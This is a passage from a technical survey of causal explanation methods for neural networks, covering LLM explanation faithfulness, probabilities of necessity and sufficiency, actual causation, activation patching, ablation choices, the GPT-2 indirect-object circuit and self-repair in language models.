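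The same question shows the limits of using a correlation as a score. GPT-3.5's explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a substantial effect of 0.28, but it still scored 0.72 because they always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an even larger effect. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03, so its score of 0.45 depends on differences too small to appear in the published figures. Reading the effects and mention rates directly is safer than relying on the score.

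These models are now more than two years old, but studies from 2026 also find influences that explanations omit. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for such influences. A language model proposes concepts that might affect a decision, varies them in the input, and tests for effects that the written reasoning does not mention. Across seven models and three decision tasks, the search found the known influences of gender and race on hiring decisions, and others that earlier manual work had missed, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing.

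Explanations can omit important causes and still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a model would answer a changed question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. Seeing the explanations eliminated between 11.0% and 36.5% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. The explanations could still be wrong about individual cases, such as a driving dilemma in which a model swerved after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, contrary to its earlier explanation.

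*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that such tests rarely measure sensitivity to prompt wording separately. If harmless rewording changes the answer as often as swapping the genders does, the swap is not evidence of hidden bias. This objection is fairly weak for the nurse example, because the preference followed the woman from one candidate to the other, which random sensitivity to wording would not explain. It is stronger for measures based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, because any change in the answers increases them. The paper also points out that asking for an explanation may alter the decision.

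Another approach is to ask the model for the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models rewrote inputs to change their own predictions, and larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Most of the edits were small, and those of larger models overlapped more with the words people had marked as important. But a successful edit need not involve the reason for the original answer. Adding a sentence about food poisoning would turn almost any favourable restaurant review into an unfavourable one, whether the model had originally responded to the food, the service or the view.

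## Explaining one prediction by necessary and sufficient causes

A mention of food poisoning can be enough for a model to classify a restaurant review as negative, but if the review also complains about the service and the prices, deleting that mention may not change the prediction. A feature can therefore be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, and an average causal effect mixes the two properties. Pearl defined a separate probability for each property in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what can be learned about these probabilities from data.

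Let X be a possible cause and Y an outcome, each either 1 or 0. Y₁ is the value Y would take if X were set to 1, and Y₀ is the value it would take if X were set to 0.

probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0)

Among cases where the cause and outcome both occurred, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share in which the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. A court needs this figure to decide whether a chemical made a particular worker ill. Among cases where neither occurred, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share in which adding the cause would have produced the outcome. A health official needs it to judge the danger of exposing healthy people. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all cases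 in which the outcome would occur with the cause but not without it.

### A network with two sufficient inputs

Network B outputs 0.9 if a scan has a shadow, a tag or both, and 0.1 if it has neither. An output above 0.5 counts as a positive decision. The table uses the same hospital's scans as before.

| Shadow (S) | Tag (T) | Share of scans | Actual decision | Decision with tag set to 0 | Decision with tag set to 1 |
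|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Negative | Negative | Positive |

Setting the tag to 1 gives an average output of 0.9 and setting it to 0 gives 0.5, so the tag's average causal effect is 0.4. Half of all scans have a tag and a positive decision. Erasing the tag would reverse the decision only on the ones without a shadow, a tenth of all scans, so PN is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Adding a tag would reverse the decision on every untagged negative scan, so PS is 1. The last two columns differ for half of all scans, so PNS is 0.5.

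Tian and Pearl give an identity that links the three:

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS

If the outcome in a case would occur with the cause but not without it, then the cause and outcome are either both present or both absent, so these two groups contain every such case. For the tag, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5, which matches the table.

Necessity is low because most tagged scans also have a shadow. On a scan with both, erasing either one alone leaves the output at 0.9, while erasing both lowers it to 0.1. This is overdetermination, in which two causes are present and each is enough for the effect. An auditor who reported only the low necessity would miss a serious fault, since adding a tag to any negative scan turns the prediction positive.

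### Why ordinary data only bound these probabilities

Nobody can observe both Y₀ and Y₁ for the same patient, so even a perfect randomised trial may not determine the probability of necessity. Suppose X and Z are independent fair coin flips, and an analyst can see and set X but cannot see Z. One network outputs Z. Another outputs 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1. Both output 1 half the time, whether X is 0 or 1 and whether the analyst observes X or sets it. But X is never necessary for the first network's output and always necessary for the second's. The trial results are compatible with any probability of necessity from 0 to 1.

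Tian and Pearl show that two assumptions together give exact values. One is exogeneity, which means that nothing confounds X and Y. The other is monotonicity, which means that adding the cause never prevents the outcome. Under both, the probability of necessity equals the excess risk ratio:

[P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)] / P(Y = 1 | X = 1)

Courts have often accepted that an exposure caused an illness if it more than doubled the risk, because the ratio is then above one half. This reasoning greatly overestimates necessity for Network B. All tagged scans and 20% of untagged scans receive a positive decision, so the ratio is 0.8, four times the true necessity of 0.2. The network satisfies monotonicity, but the tag is not exogenous because tagged scans usually also have shadows.

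Tian and Pearl correct for confounding by adding

[P(Y = 1 | X = 0) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

For the tag, the correction is (0.2 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.6, which lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.2. Calculating it requires P(Y₀ = 1), the share of decisions that are positive when every tag is erased, so the analyst has to intervene by erasing the tags.

Rerunning the network removes the need for either assumption, because it yields both Y₀ and Y₁ for every scan. Galhotra and Halpern point out that these probabilities have a single value in a model with deterministic equations. A model that only lists conditional probabilities gives a range, unless the analyst adds assumptions about independence. For a network, the remaining error comes from sampling, and only scans that meet the condition count towards the sample. Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 runs for a margin of 0.05, so estimating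 the tag's necessity takes about 1,476 scans, because only half of all scans are tagged and positive.

Exact values are harder to use when the search for an explanation has to try many combinations of features. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, study networks that classify sets of linked items, such as the members of a chat group. In their example, a model labels a group as sports lovers. A search for necessary features returns only a few of the sports fans, while a search for sufficient features returns almost everyone, including people who only like snacks. Cai, Zhu and colleagues aim for the explanation with the highest PNS, which here is all the sports fans and nobody else.

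Because monotonicity can fail, Cai and colleagues maximise a lower bound on PNS, which is P(Y₁ = 1) + P(Y₀ = 0) − 1, or zero if that is negative. The bound equals PNS for the tag in Network B, where 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. In the coin-flip network that compares X with Z, the bound is 0 although PNS is 0.5. A search that maximises the bound could therefore miss a feature whose effect changes direction depending on another feature.

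### Necessity and sufficiency as precision and recall

Some explanation methods use "necessity" and "sufficiency" for different quantities. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) define the sufficiency of a factor as P(outcome | factor) and its necessity as P(factor | outcome). They compare these to precision and recall, which measure how well a rule such as "tagged scans are positive" predicts the decision. Precision is the share of tagged scans that are positive, and recall is the share of positive scans that are tagged.

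The next table gives both pairs of definitions for the tag. For the definitions of Watson and colleagues, it uses the hospital's scans without any intervention.

| | Necessity: Pearl | Necessity: Watson and colleagues | Sufficiency: Pearl | Sufficiency: Watson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, which ignores the tag | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Network B | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

Watson and colleagues let the analyst choose the distribution of cases, which may include interventions. Intervening removes confounding, but the analyst still needs a baseline to compare the figures with. If a coin decided which scans carried a tag, both of their figures for Network A would be 0.5, because half the scans are positive and half are tagged. Their framework can also reproduce Pearl's definitions if the distribution is built from counterfactual runs. Pearl's necessity then becomes the sufficiency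 of *removing* the cause for the *opposite* outcome.

Their method, LENS, is more useful for its search over sets of features, which starts with the smallest sets and returns every minimal set whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold. In one test, a network wrongly classified the shortened film review "read book forget movie" as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for this prediction, and replacing any one of them with "plate" made it negative. The researchers chose "plate" because the network treated the usual placeholder for unknown words as positive rather than neutral.

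The search covers every subset of the features, so ten features give 1,024 subsets and thirty give over a billion. Watson and colleagues call the resulting restriction to small problems "a feature, not a bug", since people struggle to follow long explanations. This is reasonable for a letter to a loan applicant, but an auditor needs to find the cause of a wrong decision even if it is a combination of ten features that is hard to follow.

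### Actual causes

PN and PS describe groups of cases. For a single scan with both a shadow and a tag, the obvious test is what lawyers call the "but for" test, under which a feature is a cause if the decision would have been different without it. Removing only the tag would not change the decision, and neither would removing only the shadow, so under this test neither is a cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to deal with such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, presents three versions, which share this outline. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

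1. X = x and the outcome both occurred;
2. changing X would have prevented the outcome, while certain other variables W stayed at chosen values;
3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ in which values W may take. The original 2001 version allows values that did not occur, as long as the outcome still follows when X keeps its actual value. For the overdetermined scan, the analyst may therefore suppose that the shadow is absent. The outcome then depends on the tag, so the tag is a cause. The shadow is also a cause by the same reasoning.

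Halpern's 2015 version allows W to be held only at its actual values. Erasing the tag while the shadow stays in place does not change the decision, so the tag alone is not a cause. Erasing both changes the decision, so the pair is the cause and each feature is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under this definition.

The stricter rule helps in cases of preemption, where one cause acts before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, but Suzy's rock gets there first and Billy's never hits. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. No set of actual facts, held fixed, makes the breakage depend on Billy's throw, so the rule doesn't count his throw as a cause.

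A definition that can hold intermediate events fixed depends on which events the model includes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty et al., 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. The bank would also have rejected her if she had been a man, because it would have checked her score, or if her score had been better, because she would still have been a woman. The but-for test again finds no cause. But Alice never failed a credit check, and if that fact is held fixed, she would have received the loan as a man, so her gender is the actual cause and her credit is not.

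This verdict may not hold for a neural network that imitates the bank. Suppose the network receives only gender and credit, and approves only men with good credit. Its decisions match the bank's exactly, but a description of its inputs and decisions has no variable for failing a credit check. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, gender and credit are then joint causes of Alice's rejection. To identify gender alone as the cause, a researcher would have to find an activation inside the network that plays the role of the credit check.

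Halpern's definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. The tag has a responsibility of ½ on a scan that also has a shadow, and 1 on a scan with only a tag. Urbaniak and colleagues instead average over many random choices of which variables to change and which to hold fixed. Sampling makes larger models manageable, but it can miss a rare dependency. In the worst case, finding one may take as much work as trying every combination. The analyst must also supply a complete causal model and set the probability of each choice.

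### Computing causes when inputs depend on one another

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause to networks with yes-or-no inputs. The user supplies a structural causal model of how the inputs influence one another, and the algorithm returns every minimal cause of a given prediction.

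In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, above the bank's limit of 0.5. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure (lending without collateral). Removing the high expenses lowers the risk to 0.41, so they are a cause. Removing the negative cash flow alone does not lower the risk enough, because the assumed equations then give the applicant unsecured exposure. Removing it while keeping unsecured exposure absent, as it actually was, lowers the risk below 0.5, so negative cash flow is also a cause.

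In the model, a background factor reverses the usual relationship for this applicant, so better cash flow creates unsecured exposure, which is a strange result. The mathematics is sound, but the list of causes depends on equations that a loan officer might reject.

The computation is demanding because each variable has three possible roles. It can be part of the cause, held fixed, or left free to respond, so 28 variables give 3²⁸ combinations, or about 23 trillion. The algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output for whole groups of combinations and discards any group that cannot change the prediction. It finished every test with up to 28 variables within three minutes, but none with 34. An exhaustive search could handle up to 20 variables. Of the completed tests, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so a method that stops at the first would often give an incomplete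 answer. Limiting causes to eight variables would also leave many out, since it would have kept only 59.4% of the causes in a test of cause sizes.

Strobel and colleagues also examined a network that selects households in the US food-assistance programme to be checked for benefit errors. The median number of causes per selected household was 23. It rose to 50 when they treated the inputs as independent, and they call 14.9% of those causes spurious. The label is correct for claims about a change in a household's circumstances, but not for claims about the network's calculation. Either way, a caseworker would struggle to use a list of 23 alternative causes.

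### Components that single removals miss

Overdetermination can also occur among the components inside a network. Researchers commonly remove one component at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, objects that this test overlooks redundant causes. Suppose each of two neurons alone can bring a third close to its maximum activation. When both are active, removing either one barely lowers the third's activation, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters.

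A related problem is preemption, in which a main component may produce the output while a backup stays inactive unless the main one fails, as happens in the self-repair of some language models. Mueller expects single removals to find the main component and miss the backup. But if the backup compensates well enough, removing the main component barely changes the output, so the test misses both. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28.

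Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to one another's effects, so removing any one of them still makes a measurable difference. Later work gives more support to the concern that overdetermination occurs. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a readable unit that distinguishes function words from content words changed the next-token predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since training had spread the same information over many units.

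Mueller argues that an incomplete list of components may not be good enough, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Researchers would then keep missing the same kinds of mechanism.

### Remedies for redundancy and their cost

Mueller's easiest remedy is to add components, which tests for sufficiency, as well as remove them, which tests for necessity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains a minimal example in which two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. When the input is 1, removing either unit alone doesn't change the output. A circuit containing only A or only B also reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, so comparing their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But when the input is 0, setting either unit to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both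 units are connected to the output.

Using both tests roughly doubles the number of runs and still misses some causes. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three units are active, and 0 otherwise. Removing one unit when all three are active leaves the output at 1, and adding one when none are active leaves it at 0. Neither test detects any of the three units, even though the output depends on all of them.

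Testing sets of components would find causes that single removals miss, but the number of sets grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset, but only within small groups of neurons that an earlier analysis had selected. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, in which the researcher repeatedly adds the most promising component to the set. This takes much less computation, but the researcher has no basis for choosing the first component if no single removal has an effect.

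Gong and colleagues avoid most of this cost when part of the mechanism is already known. They remove the known components first, then measure how much more damage each other component's removal does than it did in the intact network:

score of u = effect of removing u after the known set − effect of removing u alone

On the overdetermined scan, the tag looks as irrelevant as a blank corner of the image until someone erases the shadow. Gong and colleagues prove that the same can happen inside a network, where measuring single components of the intact network may not distinguish a perfectly inactive backup from a component that does nothing.

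The researchers tested the score on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified eight backups for the three main heads. The score ranks a randomly chosen backup above another randomly chosen remaining head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals. Computing it takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 runs per prompt for the 141 remaining heads. The result depends on removing the right components first. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. The method therefore requires a partial account of the mechanism, which it can then extend.

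If many units carry the same information, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* recommends removing the direction in the activations that represents that information, which deletes it from all the units at once. This single intervention can replace testing thousands of combinations of units. But the researcher must already know the direction, and removing it may also remove other information that lies along it.

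### Chains of causes that do not connect

Mueller's other objection concerns causal chains. A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. In a standard example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the boulder does not cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger.

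The same thing happens in a small network with the equations B = A and C = B − A. Changing A changes B, and changing B while A stays fixed changes C. But changing A doesn't change C, because its influence through B cancels its direct influence.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee that dependence is transitive in a chain from A through B to C. B must lie on every path from A to C, and some value of A must produce each possible value of B. Individual neurons rarely meet these conditions, so Mueller advises researchers to assume that dependence in networks is generally not transitive. This advice is too strong, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and C may still depend on A when they fail. In a network with continuous values, effects should rarely cancel exactly, although the effect of A on C may be very small.

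Mueller also suggests that chains through a whole layer would be transitive, because every path passes through it. This can fail if an earlier neuron changes only one number in that layer and the output depends on a different one. The layer then depends on the neuron and the output depends on the layer, but the output does not depend on the neuron. It is safest to change the first variable in a chain and measure the last directly, which takes only one more run per input.

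It is harder to decide whether to keep a component that affects later components but has little measurable effect on the output. Mueller's example is Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list from 3 to 4. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this behaviour in which one mechanism copies earlier parts of the list and another produces the next item in a sequence. The succession feature, in layer 3, had no incoming connections, so the circuit did not explain how the model recognised a sequence.

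Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's prediction. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in the earliest layer, then features for lists of numbers in any order, and then features for increasing sequences. Other features picked out the commas between the numbers. Together, these features suggest that the model builds up succession in stages, mainly for numbers. The evidence comes from one case and relies on hand-written descriptions of the features. It also does not establish that the early features had no effect on the final prediction, because their effects may have fallen below the original search's cutoff.

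Keeping every such local cause would make the circuit too large to understand. The new search also returned features for bracketed citation numbers, probably because the test texts contained many. Mueller recommends using more varied texts, so that features specific to one format drop out, and checking the result on texts that differ from the originals in controlled ways. How many local causes to keep depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to edit or shrink a model may need only the components that change its output, while someone who wants to predict its behaviour on new inputs also needs to know how those components arise.

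Mueller still favors interventions despite both objections. Theories that define causes by regular association would bring back the confusion between causes and correlates, and it is unclear what a theory based on the transfer of a conserved quantity would measure in a modern language model. Changing theories also might not solve the problem of backups. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, notes that preemption is also a problem for accounts of causation based on regularities and on physical processes.

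## Replacing activations inside the network

A backup can hide a component's effect, so the result of an internal experiment depends on what the rest of the network is doing when the researcher intervenes. Most of these experiments study transformer language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads copy information from the streams of earlier tokens and add it to the current token's stream. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each token separately and add their results to its stream. A final matrix converts the last token's stream into logits.

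### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the basic experiment with a model that completes sentences about landmarks.

1. Choose an original prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and a contrasting one, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose a component, such as the output of one MLP, and an outcome measure, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris".
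3. Run the contrasting prompt and save the component's activation.
4. Run the original prompt, overwrite the component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers respond.
5. Compare the outcome with that of the ordinary run, then repeat for other components.

The contrasting prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so replacing an activation that only encodes the language should change nothing. With an Italian prompt about the Colosseum, the experiment would detect that activation but might miss the ones that identify the landmark. A component that does the same thing on both prompts may therefore be essential to the answer even if replacing its activation has no measured effect.

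Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one token and layer, and then moving to single heads and MLPs.

### Choosing a replacement value

Ablation removes a component's contribution without requiring a matched prompt, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement value. Suppose a unit h is 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the rest. One network outputs (h − 5)², which is always 1, so the unit's value makes no difference. Another outputs h − 5, which is −1 or 1 depending on the unit. The table shows the average squared difference between the ablated and original outputs.

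| Method | Replacement for h | Error when the output is (h − 5)² | Error when the output is h − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 576 | 26 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a random input | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant with the lowest average error | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation is based on the assumption that zero means "absent". For this unit, zero is far outside the usual range, so the large errors mostly reflect how unusual the replacement is. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results in a language model, perhaps because later components depend on an activation's usual average.

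Mean ablation removes whatever varies across a reference set of inputs and keeps whatever is constant. It assumes that later layers treat the average as neutral. This assumption fails in the first network, where the average of h is 5, a value h never takes. Setting h to 5 changes an output that no real value of h would change.

Resample ablation inserts only values that the component takes on real inputs. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled of the older methods, provided the researcher averages over many random inputs. But it adds information from another input as well as removing the original information. In the second network, half of the replacements give the wrong sign, and the average error is twice that of mean ablation. Resample ablation also assumes that an activation from one input makes sense in the middle of a run on another, which is not always true.

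Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replace an activation with the constant that minimises the ablated network's average loss. Resampling the activation from independently chosen inputs cannot give a lower average loss, because it averages the losses that different constants would give. They report that their method finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier kinds of ablation. The method relies on the loss measuring the behaviour of interest, and the best constant may change with the dataset.

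Optimal ablation is therefore good for measuring how well the network could perform without a component's information, but less suitable for identifying which information the component carries. For that, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing the component's activations with ones from a contrasting prompt, which can change one property while holding the others fixed.

### Restoring and corrupting

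Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the contrasting prompt "corrupted". If they copy a clean activation into the corrupted run, they can express the result as a recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to models that answer questions about images. The researchers add enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restore one component at a time. They measure the outcome as the logit of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one. If this difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the recovery is 3/4.

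The recovery score can be misleading when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. If they differ by 0.1 logits, a patch that raises the outcome by 0.2 logits has a recovery of 200%. Reporting the raw differences as well is safer.

Heimersheim and Nanda call copying clean activations into a corrupted run "denoising", and the reverse "noising". For noising, the natural score is the share of the behaviour lost:

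loss = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose the scan classifier has two hidden units, h₁ = S and h₂ = T. The clean input has a shadow and a tag, so the units are (1, 1), and the corrupted input has neither, so they are (0, 0).

| Output | Recovery from restoring h₁ | Loss from corrupting h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if either unit is 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 only if both units are 1 | 0% | 100% |
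| Average of the two units | 50% | 50% |

The results for h₂ are the same. Corrupting one unit at a time doesn't change the output when either unit suffices, because the clean run is overdetermined, and restoring one unit at a time doesn't change it when both are needed. The two tests agree only for the network that averages its units.

Restoring a late component can also recover the full behaviour without revealing the earlier steps. In a hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron recovers the answer because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour.

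### Total, direct and indirect effects

Activation patching grew out of mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may help patients directly but also give them headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches may affect their recovery too. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated the parts of a language model as mediators between the prompt and the prediction, like the aspirin between the drug and recovery.

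In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". They then changed "nurse" to "man". For any chosen component, this change has three effects, each measured against the ordinary run on "nurse".

| Effect | Word in the prompt | Component's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Total | man | Responds to the new word |
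| Direct | man | Keeps its value for "nurse" |
| Indirect | nurse | Takes its value for "man" |

In their worked example, the ratio is 0.14 for "nurse" and 13.1 for "man". They define an effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Activation patching measures the indirect effect, because it keeps the prompt the same and changes only the component's activation.

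The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The intervention changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. Many heads reduced the effect, so the chosen 10 could match the combined result even though the other 134 were active, because those heads partly cancelled one another.

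The result was different for neurons. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects added up to 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues attribute the gap to neurons reinforcing one another. Part of it could come from the outcome measure, which is a ratio of probabilities, because effects that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. Many small effects that sum to 4.0 would combine to about e⁴ − 1, or 54, even if the neurons' contributions to the logits only added up. However, Vig and colleagues found their results robust to other measures, so the scale may not fully explain the gap.

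McGrath and colleagues use the same terms for an intervention that starts at a component instead of the prompt. The total effect of changing a head includes the responses of all later components. The direct effect is the effect of changing the head while holding all other components at their original values. The indirect effect is the effect of leaving the head unchanged but giving later components the values they would have had if it had changed. Readers need to know which usage a paper follows, because the "indirect effect of a head" in Vig and colleagues' sense includes the head's direct contribution to the logits, which McGrath and colleagues exclude.

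### Patching a single path

Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of a component. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure a component's influence on a single receiver, such as the logits or the input to a later head. They first save the activations from the original and contrasting prompts. Then they rerun the original prompt with the sending head set to its contrasting value and every other head frozen at its original value, and save the resulting input to the receiver. Finally, they run the original prompt again, replace only the receiver's input with the saved one, and recompute everything after it. They do not freeze the MLPs, so a "direct" path between heads can still pass through MLPs.

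Suppose a network computes y = h₁ + h₃, where h₃ copies h₁, and h₁ is 1. Changing h₁ to 0 lowers y from 2 to 0. Making that change only along the direct path from h₁ to y lowers y to 1, and so does making it only along the path through h₃. If y were 2h₃ instead, the total effect would be the same, but the direct path would have no effect. Path patching can therefore distinguish a component that amplifies a signal from one that is the signal's only route to the output.

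### How GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object

The best-known use of path patching is Wang and colleagues' analysis of sentences like the one about Mary and John, which names John twice and should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the average logit difference was 3.56. A model can get the right answer by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other.

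"Interpretability in the Wild" used contrasting prompts that kept the sentence structure but had three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. The paper used path patching to work backwards from the logits, finding first the attention heads that affected the answer directly, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on towards the input. It found 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
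|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about a name to the next token |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that a name has already appeared |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
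| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Contribute more when the Name Movers are missing |

They then tested the proposed roles separately. For example, they calculated what each Name Mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Patching also helped show what the S-Inhibition heads communicate. The experiment replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences that reversed the positions of the names, the identity of the repeated name, or both. Reversing the position information changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the identity information lowered it only to 1.77. Reversing both gave −3.16. The heads therefore transmit both kinds of information, but mainly position.

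*Interpretability in the Wild* tested the whole circuit by replacing the activation of each head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler version without the backup heads and Negative Name Movers did about as well, so this score could not establish that the circuit was complete. The paper then compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. A search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap between the two of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original difference.

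If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the correct name should mislead it. Adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the other name. This successful prediction is good evidence for the role of duplicate detection, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

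The most surprising result came from removing all three Name Movers, which lowered the logit difference by only 5% because other heads compensated. The eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal were labelled Backup Name Movers, but only four of them normally behave like Name Movers. One of the others usually favours the wrong name.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with that layer's outputs on 15 other prompts.

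The outcome was the logit of the model's most likely next token. To estimate a layer's direct effect, they applied the model's final matrix to that layer's output alone. To measure its total effect, they ablated the layer and ran the rest of the model. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also damage later layers that depend on it.

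Two responses to ablation accounted for the difference between a layer's direct and total effects. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the predicted token. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the most likely token, but lowered it less after an ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 2 logits would have a total effect of only 0.6.

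Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variance in how much the later layers changed. This does not mean the model recovered 92% of what it lost. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from MLPs suppressing the answer less, and other attention layers contributed little, so the name "Hydra effect" fits the earlier layers better.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes damages components by accident and favors networks that still work when this happens, but they did not test this idea.

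A component can have a large direct effect but a small total effect because of self-repair, where it contributes to the output but something else takes over when it is missing. The same pattern can occur when a later layer cancels the component's contribution even without an intervention, so the component makes little difference to the intact network's output. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare the later layers' contributions before and after the ablation.

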